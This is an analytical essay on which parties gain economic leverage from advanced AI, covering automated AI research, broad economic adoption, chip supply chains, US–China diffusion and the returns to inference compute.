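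The scenario shows how a lead could grow, but it doesn't explain why one company has the lead. It assumes that the other companies are three to nine months behind. At ten times the usual pace, a company would make two and a half years of ordinary progress in three months and seven and a half years in nine, so the scenario's outcome depends heavily on that assumption. If two companies automated their research in the same month, both would speed up and neither would gain on the other.

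OpenBrain also has enormous new data centres. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that by the end of 2027 a leading company will run about a million superintelligent AIs at 50 times human speed on just 6% of its compute, and use about 35% for experiments. Even in this scenario the leader needs a lot of chips, so the scenario doesn't show whether better software would be enough without them. Its pace of progress is also on the fast side. Davidson and Houlden estimate very roughly that their own model gives a 20% chance of faster progress.

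Anthropic makes a weaker claim about competition. It describes three possible futures: AI progress stalls, AI does most of the research under human direction, or AI builds its successors by itself. In the third, it expects the pace to depend on how much compute is available and how quickly AI finds more efficient methods. The first factor favours compute owners and the second favours developers. Anthropic warns that a company that keeps going while others pause could take the lead, and that if one company paused alone, another would be in front. That suggests a close race in which the leader can change quickly. Anthropic doesn't argue that the winner of such a race would stay ahead, although as a developer it could benefit if investors believed this.

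*On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, an essay from early 2026, says that automated research could change how AI companies compete, but it doesn't predict a lasting lead for any of them. Amodei has said that human researchers at a single developer make training about four times as efficient each year. The essay suggests that automation might raise this to 4.8 times, 8 times or, in an extreme case, 40 times. After a year, the developer's training would be 20% more efficient than that of a rival still relying on people in the first case, twice as efficient in the second and ten times as efficient in the third. But the essay also says that all the major American developers have begun automating their research, so the rival probably wouldn't be relying on people for long.

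Eth and Davidson mention the danger of one company "pulling far ahead" only in passing, as a reason for developers to want assurance about what their competitors are doing. Their argument is about how fast AI could improve, but to keep a lead, a developer must also keep its discoveries from its rivals and have enough chips to test its ideas.

It must also keep those chips, which matters for a developer that rents them. Suppose the leader in the first table loses half its chips, and therefore half its AI researchers, after its tenth doubling. To replace them, it has to double the efficiency of its software once more with half the workforce. That takes about two months if *r* is 1.2, six months if *r* is 1, and 34 months if *r* is 0.8. A compute owner that threatened to end the lease would have little leverage in the first case and a great deal in the last. The developer would recover more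 slowly in all three cases if it also needed the missing chips for experiments.

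## The case that wide use across the economy matters more than automated research

Even if a developer automates its research, most of the value of AI may come from AI doing ordinary jobs. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, the two sceptics mentioned above, argue this in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, where "R&D" means research and development of every kind, from new drugs to new algorithms. The people they disagree with include the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, who have all singled out faster science as a main benefit of AI. Erdil and Barnett have a commercial interest of their own, since they later helped found Mechanize, a company that builds training environments for AI models.

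### How much growth comes from research

Between 1988 and 2022, American workers' output per hour grew by about 1.9% a year. About half of that growth came from *capital deepening*, or giving each worker more machines, buildings and software. Another 0.8 percentage points came from *total factor productivity*, the growth that remains after accounting for extra workers and equipment.

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics attributes only about 0.2 of those 0.8 points to privately funded research. Erdil and Barnett add a similar amount for publicly funded research, based on a 2023 study by Fieldhouse and Mertens. Together, that makes about 0.4 points out of 1.9, or about a fifth. They attribute much of the rest to better management, workers learning on the job and existing knowledge reaching more firms.

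Erdil and Barnett also estimate that 1% more labour of all kinds raises output by about 0.6%, probably five times the effect of 1% more R&D. The United States spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour. They conclude that AI will create most value by automating the work employers now spend most on.

A weakness of this comparison is that the same number of AI workers would expand research far more than the rest of the economy, because research is so much smaller. Suppose that each AI worker can replace one person, that there are 20 ordinary workers for every researcher, and that research equipment grows along with the number of researchers. On Erdil and Barnett's figures, output then rises with the 0.6 power of ordinary labour and the 0.12 power of research. The table shows the eventual rise in output.

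| AI workers added | If all do ordinary work | If all do research |
|---|---|---|
| As many as there are researchers now | 3% | 9% |
| 20 times as many | 52% | 44% |

The first AI workers would therefore be worth about three times as much in research as in ordinary jobs, while a very large AI workforce would be worth slightly more in ordinary jobs. Erdil and Barnett also discuss a 2020 paper by Bloom and colleagues, whose figures imply that research has half the effect of labour instead of a fifth. On those figures, AI workers would be worth more in research in both cases.

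But the table counts benefits to everyone, while companies care about their own profits. Erdil and Barnett point out that a firm usually keeps only a small part of the value of its research, because other firms learn from it. A company might therefore earn more by using AI to process insurance claims, even if society would gain more from using it to look for new drugs.

### What research needs besides thought

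Erdil and Barnett doubt that the software feedback loop could last long on a fixed stock of chips, because research takes experiments as well as researchers.

How much this matters depends on how easily one input can replace the other, which economists measure with the *elasticity of substitution*. If it is below 1, a shortage of one input eventually limits output, however much there is of the other. Oberfield and Raval estimated it at 0.7 for labour and equipment in American factories. If the same number applied to AI research, and if researchers and experiments counted equally at the start, the standard formula implies that even an unlimited number of AI researchers could make research only about five times as fast. That is partly why Erdil and Barnett doubt that the feedback loop would make software ten times as efficient. But they admit that nobody has a good estimate for AI research,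 so the factory figure is only a reason for caution.

Research can also take a lot of physical work. Erdil and Barnett reviewed 14 tasks that medical scientists do and judged that AI could do only 6 by abstract reasoning alone. Of the five most important tasks, which include handling toxic materials and preparing tissue samples, only one qualified. They infer that an AI able to do the whole job could already do most other jobs, so AI wouldn't "first automate science, then automate everything else".

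The point about tissue samples is reasonable for medicine, but AI researchers work almost entirely on computers. Erdil and Barnett think fully automating research would still require AI to complete long projects, use software skillfully and coordinate with colleagues, which is harder than solving a well-defined problem. But many office jobs need the same skills, and it isn't clear why AI would learn them for accounting before it learned them for AI research.

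### What the critics say

Critics of Erdil and Barnett give several reasons to expect AI research to be automated early. If the first capable AI workers need a lot of inference compute, they will be expensive, so employers will use them to replace highly paid people. An AI that costs $200 an hour could be worth using in place of a researcher who costs $500, but not a clerk who costs $30. Mistakes also matter less in research than in surgery, because one good idea can make up for a hundred bad ones. Few laws require a human to do AI research, and developers already know the work well and have years of internal records to train on.

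Critics also argue that research may have contributed little to growth historically because scientists are scarce and take decades to train, in which case the historical figures are a poor guide to a world where a developer can copy them. Erdil and Barnett anticipate this objection, arguing that programming tools and laboratory equipment have already automated large parts of research without any dramatic acceleration. The critics answer that AI coding tools had only just become good when Erdil and Barnett wrote, and that many organisations hadn't yet started using them.

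Some of the disagreement is about what "value" means. A cure for cancer would be worth much more to patients than it would add to economic output. Barnett argues that technological progress itself depends on infrastructure, tools and ordinary labour, both to make discoveries and to put them to use, so automating all of that labour would do more for progress than automating researchers alone. He says he isn't ranking progress below other things.

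This deals fairly well with the cancer example, but it doesn't address the critics' point that better AI, chips, cyberweapons or military technology could give a country power far out of proportion to its share of the economy. Even if Erdil and Barnett are right about where most of the money will come from, they could be wrong about who will have leverage.

### Why inventors don't always win

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, also emphasises wide use in his 2024 book, *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*. He argues that a country's power depends more on *diffusion*, meaning how widely and quickly it puts *general-purpose technologies* to use, than on whether it invented them or dominated the new industries around them, the questions most scholars had asked. General-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computers, keep improving, have uses in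 most industries and make other inventions more useful.

In the late nineteenth century, Germany had the leading chemists, but the United States spread machine tools and basic chemical processes across many more industries and overtook Britain. In the 1980s, Japan led in consumer electronics, but computers spread faster and further through the American economy. New technology can take a long time to spread. Ding says in the South China Morning Post interview *China vs. USA* (2026) that electricity's productivity gains in America came four decades after the first electric dynamo, because other inventions had to come first.

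Ding thinks the countries that do best are those that train many ordinary engineers. Workers learned from night lectures at mechanics' institutes during Britain's industrial revolution, and from computer science degrees in the computer age. *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI* (Ding, 2023), his testimony to a US Senate committee, also cites two studies. One found that measures of how widely information about new products and methods was spreading predicted later productivity better than research spending and patents did. The other estimated that 93% of productivity growth in rich countries came from knowledge that originated abroad. If so, inventing a technology first doesn't stop other countries from getting most of the benefit.

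Several scholars discuss the book in *Jeffrey Ding’s Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025). Daniel Drezner finds the history persuasive but says it helps only in hindsight, because nobody can tell in advance which technologies will prove general-purpose. Ding replies that researchers can get some idea by counting how many different kinds of patent mention a technology. Drezner also complains that the theory leaves out politics. Ding agrees this needs more work and adds that wide use has a political disadvantage, because its benefits go to many scattered groups, while support for one industry has a few obvious winners.

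For AI, the most important objection comes from Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen, who ask whether AI is a special case because it could replace workers unusually fast and drive its own spread. Unlike an electric motor, which couldn't redesign the factory around itself, an AI system might be able to clean up a company's records, connect its software and train its staff. In that case, faster research could shorten the decades that Ding's theory allows for. Ding's reply to his reviewers doesn't address this objection.

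Ding limits the theory to explaining long-run economic growth. He told the Senate committee that inventing first may deserve more attention when the concern is military power or control of global supply chains, which are two of the main ways one country can gain leverage over another.

### The United States and China

Ding believes that the United States is better placed than China to spread AI across its economy. In his testimony he counted 159 American universities with at least one researcher who had published at a leading AI conference, against 29 in China. He also split a 2020 index of national innovation into measures of invention and measures of diffusion. China's average world ranking was close to that of the United States on invention (13.8 against 11.9) but much lower on diffusion (47.2 against 26.9). In 2018, American firms used cloud computing at more than twice the Chinese rate.

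These figures predate most of today's AI, and other writers now see things differently. Stimson Center's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (2026) claims that China "may already be years ahead" in deploying AI in places such as factories, ports and hospitals. Chan (2026) is more cautious in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, his testimony to a US House committee. He says that China's best models trail America's by several months or more, but that Chinese policymakers care more about using AI across the economy than about building human-level AI first. Their "AI Plus" programme promotes AI in manufacturing, health care, education and government.

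Chan reports that Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, a website where developers share open-weight models, and that one Chinese company, Unitree, made more than 5,000 humanoid robots last year. Neither number is good evidence about productivity, because a company can download a model and never use it, and 5,000 robots are very few compared with China's industrial workforce. The evidence isn't enough to tell which country is ahead in wide use of AI.

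The Trump administration's AI Action Plan identifies slow adoption as a bottleneck, which is close to Ding's view, but he thinks the administration has done much more to damage America's ability to spread AI than to help it. He has elsewhere warned against excluding Chinese students, who add to the number of engineers. CSIS's *U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition* reports his advice to concentrate on "running fast" instead of restricting China's access to advanced technology. In RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025), he calls for a national strategy based on a "diffusion marathon" rather than a sprint to human-level AI.

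Chan would keep the export controls on advanced chips, which he says have slowed China in the short term, but he wants most of the effort to go into electricity, open-weight models and computing power for academic research. Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, take a middle position. They count at least five AI races between the two countries, including one to innovate and another to integrate AI into the economy, and think reaching the frontier first isn't enough to win.

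### When faster research would win anyway

A developer whose research produces a better model can still save its customers less money than a rival whose model is used for more tasks. Suppose developers A and B each have customers that spend a total of $100 billion a year on office work, and every task costs the same. A's model cuts the cost of a task by 60%, but its customers use it for only 5% of their tasks. B's model cuts the cost by 40%, and its customers use it for 25% of their tasks. A's customers save 3%, or $3 billion a year, while B's save 10%, or $10 billion.

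Suppose that A automates its research and its model keeps getting better at the tasks it already does. Even if the model did those tasks for free, A's customers would save only 5%, half of what B's customers already save. A's research can close the gap only if it also leads customers to use the model for more of their tasks. To match B's savings, they would have to use it for about 17% of their tasks if it saved 60% per task, or 10% if it saved 100%.

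If better research doubles the use of A's model every year, while the use of B's grows by 5 percentage points a year, A's customers save 12% after two years and B's save 14%. After three years, A's customers save 24% and B's save 16%. But if B matches the quality of A's model by the end of the second year, its customers already save 21% then, compared with 12% for A's. A's research therefore puts its customers' savings ahead if it makes the model useful for many more tasks and B can't soon copy the improvement.

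Whether research can do the first of these depends on why customers weren't using the model. A better model would help any customers who had tried it and found that it made too many mistakes or couldn't operate their software. It would help less if the obstacle were a regulator, untrained staff or a manager who didn't want to reorganise the department. The technology publisher Tim O'Reilly, who applies Ding's theory to companies, thinks adoption is slow mainly for organisational reasons. If he is right, a developer could automate its research and then wait years for its customers to use the results.

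Cheap models also help B. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports that the cost of reaching a given level of performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023 on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games of skill. If office work followed the same pattern, a task that cost $13 with the best model would cost about $1 a year later, so many deployers could reasonably wait. Epoch AI also estimates that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run between 33 million and 171 million AI agents at once on frontier models, or billions on efficient open-weight ones. A chip shortage would therefore be a much bigger obstacle to using the best model everywhere than to using a good one.

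### How far AI has spread

In a survey of 1,106 employed American adults that Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos published in August 2026, one in five said AI now did work they had once handed to a colleague or contractor. This is better evidence of use than the number of people who have tried a chatbot, because it concerns work that somebody else used to do. However, nobody has shown that AI already does 25% of the tasks in an ordinary office.

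The survey result is still far from a measure of savings. It relies on workers' own reports, and it counts a person who hands over one small job a month the same as one who hands over half their work. If the workers who reported using AI had each given it 5% of their tasks, and nobody else had given it any, AI would be doing only 1% of all tasks. The answers also don't show whether the work was any good or how long it took to check. A software team could use AI to write twice as much code but release no more products, because people would still have to test the code and decide what to build.

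The survey supports Erdil and Barnett in one respect, since AI has moved into ordinary jobs well before anyone has fully automated research. It doesn't show that this has produced much value yet, though Ding would say it is too early to expect much value.

### Why value doesn't guarantee leverage

Wide use can create great value for deployers without giving them any leverage over their AI suppliers. Suppose a hospital saves $10 million a year with one model and could save $9 million with another at the same price. The first developer can charge the hospital at most $1 million more than the second. If there is no second model, the first developer can charge nearly the whole $10 million, even though its model is equally useful to the hospital in both cases.

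Deployers have some alternatives. Chan gives the example of Airbnb, whose customer service agent relies heavily on Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Airbnb's chief executive has called Qwen fast, capable and inexpensive. Willison (2026) quotes the policy writer Dean Ball, who says that developers recover a significant part of a frontier model's cost in the first few months after release, before competition drives down their margins. A deployer that can wait a few months should therefore get a better price. But Ball is describing how developers make money, and falling margins don't prove that many customers could easily switch.

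Wide use can make it harder for customers to switch to another model. A company that uses a model for 5% of its tasks can replace it without much trouble. One that uses it for 25% has probably written instructions for it, connected it to its records and stopped hiring people who could do the work without it. In the earlier example, B's customers would lose $10 billion a year if B cut them off and they had no replacement, while A's would lose $3 billion. B has more leverage over its customers than A has over its own because B's customers use its model more. B also has more revenue, which helps it pay for chips.

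Electricity transformed manufacturing but made manufacturers dependent on outside suppliers. O'Reilly, in an essay extracted in (Roughly) Daily's *Technology doesn’t force us… it merely opens the door*, notes that as motors spread to every part of the factory, factories stopped generating their own power and bought it from a central grid. He would like companies to use a network of smaller models to avoid the same dependence with AI.

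A deployer can also gain leverage by having something that developers need. In robotics, for example, useful data on physical work is scarce. In China, local governments have helped set up laboratories where people operate robots to produce training data. A manufacturer with thousands of machines and skilled workers could also collect such data, and ask for a lower price or a share of the revenue in return. A hospital group with unusual medical records, or a bank whose customers already trust it, could bargain in the same way, as long as the developer can't get the same thing from many others.

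Most deployers aren't in that position. A small accounting firm might save a third of its costs with AI, but its competitors can buy the same subscription, and they may all pass the savings on to their clients. No developer would notice if the firm cancelled, so it wouldn't have much say over the price unless it had a second supplier or an open-weight model it could run elsewhere. It would have even less say if developers stopped selling their best models.

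## The case that leverage spreads to chipmakers and industry

An AI developer would hardly notice if an accounting firm stopped buying AI, but it would eventually be in trouble if chipmakers stopped making chips. Tom Davidson, who helped make the estimates of *r*, wrote *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) with Hadshar and MacAskill. The paper explains when this dependence would matter by considering what happens if the software feedback loop is too weak to keep AI progress accelerating, or runs out of improvements to find.

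### Three feedback loops

In the software loop, AI does all the work that researchers and engineers now do at developers such as OpenAI. In the chip technology loop, AI takes over research and design at companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, a Dutch company whose machines print the circuits on advanced chips. Better chips run better AI, which designs better chips. In the chip production loop, robots mine the raw materials, build the chip factories and run them, so there are more chips for AI to run on, as well as better ones.

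Software has the shortest delay, since training a new model takes about three months and developers can make smaller improvements to a finished model much faster. A factory can start printing a new chip design within weeks, but printing enough chips to matter takes many months. Nvidia's revenue from AI chips has doubled about every 12 months, so Davidson and colleagues estimate that printing as many chips as already exist would take about a year. Improvements to ASML's machines take longer, because somebody has to build the machines and install them first. Entirely new factories take years, and *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report by Sytsma (2026), uses ranges of 2.5 to 6.5 years for a chip factory and 1.25 to 5.5 years for a data centre.

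Davidson and colleagues expect AI to automate software research first, because it happens entirely on computers and developers have all the records of their own work. Chip research is harder to automate because much of the knowledge passes from one specialist to the next, the specialists don't work for AI developers, and the results need laboratory testing. A developer that wants to automate chip research will probably need chip companies' data, which gives those companies something to bargain with besides chips. Chip production comes last because it needs good robots, and robotics has progressed slowly.

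### How likely, and how far

Davidson and colleagues put the chance that AI progress would accelerate at about 50% with the software loop alone, 75% with the chip technology loop as well, and 90% with all three loops. By "accelerate" they mean that each advance of a given size, such as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, takes less time than the one before. They assume that AI has already automated the relevant work and that regulation, war and other human obstacles don't get in the way.

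The 50% for software comes mainly from the estimate that *r* is 1.2. Davidson and Houlden put the chance of acceleration at about 60% using the same estimate, which gives some idea of how rough these numbers are.

The historical record is better for chips, where doubling the inputs to hardware research has led to about five doublings of the computing power a dollar buys. Davidson and colleagues expect a smaller return from AI, because it would add thinking but not laboratories, and chips are getting closer to their physical limits. They still give the chip technology loop a 65% chance of sustaining acceleration by itself, and the chip production loop an 80% chance. The argument for chip production is mostly logical. Twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, and any improvement in the robots raises the return further. Scarce raw materials could lower it, although innovation has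 more than made up for scarcity in the past.

The combined odds are also judgements. If the loops were independent and any one were enough, the separate odds would give about 83% for software and chip technology together and over 96% for all three. Davidson and colleagues' lower figures make sense if whatever could weaken one loop would probably weaken the others too.

They measure the room for growth in *effective compute*, which counts better software as if it were extra computing power. One order of magnitude is a tenfold increase. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) has the calculations:

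- Software could improve by about 12 orders of magnitude. A person's lifetime of learning takes roughly 10²⁴ operations, and Forethought guesses that training an AI as capable as the best humans will at first take 10²⁹, which leaves five orders of magnitude just to match the brain. Better data and better algorithms than the brain's might add another 4 to 10. The total is 9 to 15, and 12 is simply the midpoint.
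- Chip technology could improve by about 6. Today's chips do around 10¹³ operations per joule of energy. Landauer's limit, the least energy that erasing one bit of information can take, would allow about 3 × 10¹⁹ if each operation erases ten bits. Only about 2 of the 6 orders of magnitude are available with the present kind of chip.
- Chip production could grow by about 5. AI's share of the world's electricity could rise about 100-fold, and solar power on Earth could supply about 3,000 times as much energy as the economy now uses. Capturing all the sun's energy in space would add another 9.

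Forethought calls this a rough research note. The software estimate is the least reliable because it starts from a guess about a model that didn't exist. Davidson and colleagues give 13 in their summary and 12 everywhere else.

### Who would hold power

| What AI automates | Slowest delay | Chance that progress accelerates | Room for growth (orders of magnitude) | Who holds power, according to Davidson and colleagues |
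|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software research | Months | About 50% | About 12 | Owners of existing AI chips and algorithms |
| Software and chip research | Many months | About 75% | About 18 | The same owners, with indirect influence for the chip supply chain |
| Software, chip research and chip production | Years | About 90% | About 23 | The same owners, the chip supply chain and much of industry |

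Davidson and colleagues say that even when software improves by itself, power goes to those who own both chips and algorithms, and that whoever starts with the most chips and the best algorithms can improve fastest. Asking whether compute owners or developers gain power may therefore be a false choice in this case. Google is both, but OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their chips. Davidson and colleagues don't discuss how a developer and a compute owner would divide the gains if each had something the other needed and couldn't replace.

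They expect a software explosion to happen in the United States, which has most of the chips and most of the leading developers, and think it could concentrate power in a single company. If progress also needs better chips, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands become important. If it needs more factories, China and the Gulf states also become important because they can build quickly. In the Forethought podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether authoritarian states could lose the race to human-level AI and still come to dominate industry.

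Spreading the work among more companies doesn't give all of them leverage, though. Suppose a project needs one developer, one compute owner, one chipmaker and one company that makes chipmaking machines, none of which can be replaced. By the Shapley value, each gets 25 out of 100. If the project also needs ore from any one of 20 mining companies, the miners get only about 0.01 between them, because the project can replace any miner with another.

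Robot production shows how narrow a bottleneck can be. According to Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?*, the supply of most parts doesn't limit production. The main exception is high-precision reducers, a kind of gear, which limit the world to about 500,000 humanoid robots a year, or about 30 times current output. Robot production as a whole has been doubling about every three years, and at that pace humanoids would take almost 15 years to reach the limit. Gear makers would therefore have a lot of leverage only in a sudden robot boom, and Epoch AI expects the limit to rise as suppliers respond to demand.

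### Three ways it could happen

Davidson and colleagues describe three scenarios that they find fairly plausible. They say how fast AI would improve in each, but not which parties could withhold what from whom, so we have to infer the bargaining from the delays.

In the *gradual* scenario, progress accelerates only if AI expands chip production as well as improving software and chip designs. Progress therefore starts at about its 2020–2024 pace and becomes extremely fast only later. This scenario is the best for industry because, for years, a developer would need new chips from Nvidia and TSMC, new machines from ASML, construction firms, and governments' permission to build. Any supplier without a good substitute could hold out for better terms, but its customers would also have years to find or build one.

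In the *bumpy* scenario, software quickly improves about a thousandfold and then slows down. If the past relationship between effective compute and ability holds, that gain equals roughly one jump like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. During the burst, the leading developer would depend most on whoever owned the chips it was already using, because withholding new ones would do little harm within a few months. Chipmakers would have much more leverage once the burst ended, because the leader would be waiting for new chips while its rivals could find the same software improvements.

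In the *rapid* scenario, software improves by at least six orders of magnitude within months. AI then becomes good enough to shorten the delays in making chips and building factories, so the later loops also start fast, before the software loop has noticeably slowed. Suppliers would have very little time to use their leverage. They would still own the existing factories, and a design for a new one is no use until somebody builds it. But a threat to withhold chips for two years is weak if the customer could have its own factory in one.

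### Would suppliers keep their leverage?

Existing chips keep working when a supplier stops selling new ones. Suppose two developers have equal stocks of chips, and a chipmaker refuses to supply one of them for a year while the other's stock doubles. The first developer ends the year with half as many chips as its rival and has to double the efficiency of its software to compensate. If that efficiency doubles every three months, the refusal sets the developer back about three months. If automated research has cut the doubling time to 11 days, as in Davidson and Houlden's central forecast, the delay is about 11 days. But if software progress has slowed and a doubling takes two years, the delay is two years. The actual delay would be longer in every case, because the developer would also have used the missing chips to run experiments.

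A compute owner that rents chips to the developer can do more damage than a chipmaker, because it can take away machines the developer is already using. Compute owners therefore have more leverage than chipmakers as long as software is improving quickly.

A developer could also use a large software lead to gain control of the later stages. An appendix to Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) describes how a single company might do this. In this scenario, the company automates AI research first and gets a burst of progress. It then buys most of the world's AI chips, because its better models attract more investors or it can earn more from each chip. With a temporary monopoly on frontier AI, it sets out to acquire more than half of the world's physical capital (machines, factories and buildings).

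That last step would be hard. Forethought estimates that the company would have to overtake about $400 trillion of physical capital. If it started with $1 trillion and had nine months before a rival caught up, its machines would have to double every month, to reach $512 trillion. Forethought elsewhere estimated a doubling time of about a year once AI reaches human level, and at that rate the company would have only about $1.7 trillion after nine months. The essay called the whole plan plausible but unlikely. A later note says it is more plausible than that, because a company that had just gone through a software explosion would have AI well beyond human level.

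However, a developer could escape its suppliers without having half of the world's machines if it had a second source for the few things that only one company makes. Getting that second source could still take years. Forethought gives the example of the United States having to rediscover everything ASML has learned before it could make more chips. The developer could try to buy the supplier instead, but governments might well block the sale.

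A LessWrong commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* argued that even a small nation could outgrow everyone else if it began its intelligence explosion early enough, unless it faced a military attack or a very strong trade embargo. Suppliers could threaten such an embargo, so a head start might not remove their leverage. Another commenter, replying to *The industrial explosion*, suggested bypassing supply chains with biological robots that multiply as fast as fruit flies. If that worked, suppliers would lose their leverage, but nobody has built such a robot.

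Sytsma modelled when a head start in AI lasts by running thousands of simulations of two rival economies under different assumptions. One economy starts 3 to 24 months ahead. In some simulations the follower catches up, and in others the gap keeps growing. A self-improving AI can make the lead permanent, but so can wide use of AI, if it brings in enough data and money to build more hardware. The follower gains much more by acting while the gap is small, and can generally do little once an intelligence explosion is under way.

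If that applies to suppliers, they should use their leverage early. But that would mean turning away record orders without knowing whether an explosion was coming. Sytsma's results also depend on assumptions, and some of the most important, such as how much an AI model improves from wide use, have no data behind them. Sytsma's model also treats hardware as a single quantity, so it can't be used to estimate what one irreplaceable chipmaker could demand.

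*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) gives industry more reason for optimism, at least at first. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, used US government tables of what 402 industries buy from each other. He calculates that a fully automated economy could double its physical output about every year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction. The first doubling from today's economy would take several years, because there are few robots and too few of the machine tools that make them. Investors would bid against each other for machinery and construction workers, so the companies that already had them could charge more.

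This advantage might not last. Binder thinks an automated economy could be built almost anywhere, so customers would eventually have other places to buy from. A country or company that built one first would still have a large lead for a while. With output doubling every year, a two-year head start means four times as much production.

How much industrial companies earn also depends on how many AI developers there are. Forethought imagines American AI telling workers in German factories how to make advanced robots. If only one company sold AI that could do this, it could charge monopoly prices and keep most of the gains. If several companies sold it, competition between them might leave most of the gains to the German factory owners.

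## How much capability extra inference compute buys

Chipmakers and compute owners can charge more if customers get better work from AI by running it for longer. A deployer with enough money could then make do with a mediocre model, and would depend more on compute owners than on the developer of the best model. But if extra running time does little for a weaker model, the leading developer is hard to replace.

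### Ways to spend more on an answer

The simplest way to use more inference compute is to let a model reason for longer. The model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, so it can try a method, find a mistake and start again. Each token costs roughly the same to produce, so ten times as much reasoning costs about ten times as much.

A user can also have the model attempt a task many times and keep the best result. If each attempt has a chance *p* of succeeding, and one attempt's failure doesn't make another's more likely, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

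1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

| Chance of success per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Nearly 100% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

Generating many attempts only helps if a person or program can tell which one succeeded. A computer can run a program's tests or check a formal proof with little compute, so one success in 100 attempts is enough. With 100 business plans, somebody has to read them all and might still pick a bad one. Some systems choose the most common answer, but that answer can be wrong. If a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and the same wrong answer 40% of the time, more attempts make the system more likely to choose the wrong one.

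The third method is to have several agents work together, with one planning, others doing parts of the job and perhaps another checking the results. In tests of AI agents that analyse data, *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) found that this multiplied the cost per task by 1.7 to 4, depending on the type of model.

Ord expects extra inference to help most when there is an objective way to check the solution. He also expects it to help with work that people have to do methodically, and with work that takes them a long time, because there is more useful thinking to do before the gains tail off.

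### Why the gains level off

One reason is that even a thousand attempts will probably fail if a model almost never produces the right idea, as the bottom row of the table shows. Real attempts are also less independent than the formula assumes, because copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes.

Longer reasoning stops helping once the model has done all the thinking the task needs. In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026), a coding agent fixed one software bug 47% of the time with little reasoning and 99% with a lot, but the maximum setting did no better. Clearer instructions worked just as well, with a 99.6% success rate. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found that coding runs that used more tokens weren't more successful overall. That doesn't prove that extra reasoning is useless, since an agent may use a lot of tokens because it is stuck.

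In *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, the AI safety group Redwood Research expects an AI's cost to grow roughly in proportion to the length of the task, as a human worker's does, but only up to a certain length. Beyond that length, the AI needs more and more compute for each further gain. Redwood guesses that on tasks that are easy to check, doubling the length might take eight times as much inference. At that rate, a task eight times as long would take 512 times as much inference, while a person would charge only eight times as much. An AI that cost 1% as much as a person on the short task would cost 64% as much on the long one.

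### The early curves

Epoch AI reads OpenAI's o1 charts as showing that 100 times more inference raised the model's score on a difficult mathematics test from around 20% to around 80%, while 100 times more reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Ord infers that developers would need about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning to match the gain from 100 times more inference. Epoch AI is sceptical of that estimate because OpenAI removed the numbers from the horizontal axes, the charts have few data points, and better training algorithms have probably steepened the reinforcement learning curve since.

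A year before o1, Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson of Epoch AI estimated that ten times more inference compute improved capability as much as 3 to 10 times more pre-training compute, and that the gains often levelled off after a few tenfold increases. Developers were then increasing pre-training compute about fivefold a year, so ten times more inference compute was equivalent to roughly 8 to 17 months of growth in training runs, leaving aside any improvement in algorithms. This gave anyone with spare chips a substantial head start, but a developer could cancel it out fairly soon by training a bigger model.

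### Whether recent gains come mostly from inference

Reinforcement learning can improve a model's answers without making them longer, which adds little to the cost of each answer. It can also teach the model to make good use of longer reasoning, which raises the cost of every use. In October 2025, Ord tried to separate these two kinds of gain in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*.

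He compared Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model, with the late 2024 version of Sonnet 3.5, which he assumed Anthropic had started from. He plotted Sonnet 3.7's scores at different lengths of reasoning and used the trend to estimate what it would have scored with the same number of tokens as the older model. He credited any gain over Sonnet 3.5 at that length to reinforcement learning and the rest to extra inference.

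| Benchmark | Gain at the same length | Further gain from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (hard mathematics problems) | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (difficult science questions) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (competition mathematics) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

The longer reasoning took up to 30 times as many tokens on the MATH problems and more than 10 times as many on the science questions.

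This is a clever use of public data, but it covers only one pair of models, both now old. Ord says someone should extend it to other companies and, more importantly, to later generations of reasoning models. Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI had used the same pair and attributed only about half the gain to longer reasoning. They attributed all of the new model's improvement with reasoning switched off to training, even though its answers in that mode were still about twice as long as the older model's.

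Sonnet 3.7 could use 30 times as many tokens productively because Anthropic had trained it to. An owner with plenty of chips but only the older model probably couldn't have bought the same gain. The developer's training and the owner's chips were both necessary, much as in the bargaining examples above, so compute owners don't necessarily deserve most of the credit even if Ord's percentages are right.

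Another objection, from Redwood, is that AI may be using more compute because it is doing bigger jobs. If an AI spends $5 on a job for which a person would charge $100, and its successor spends $50 on a $1,000 job, the cost has risen tenfold but is still 5% of the human price. Redwood would call this inference scaling only if the cost rose as a share of the human price. It suspects that most progress in 2025 didn't depend on inference scaling in this sense, although its charts use invented data. The objection doesn't affect Ord's table, where both models answered the same questions, but it does mean that rising bills for AI agents don't by themselves show that AI is getting less economical.

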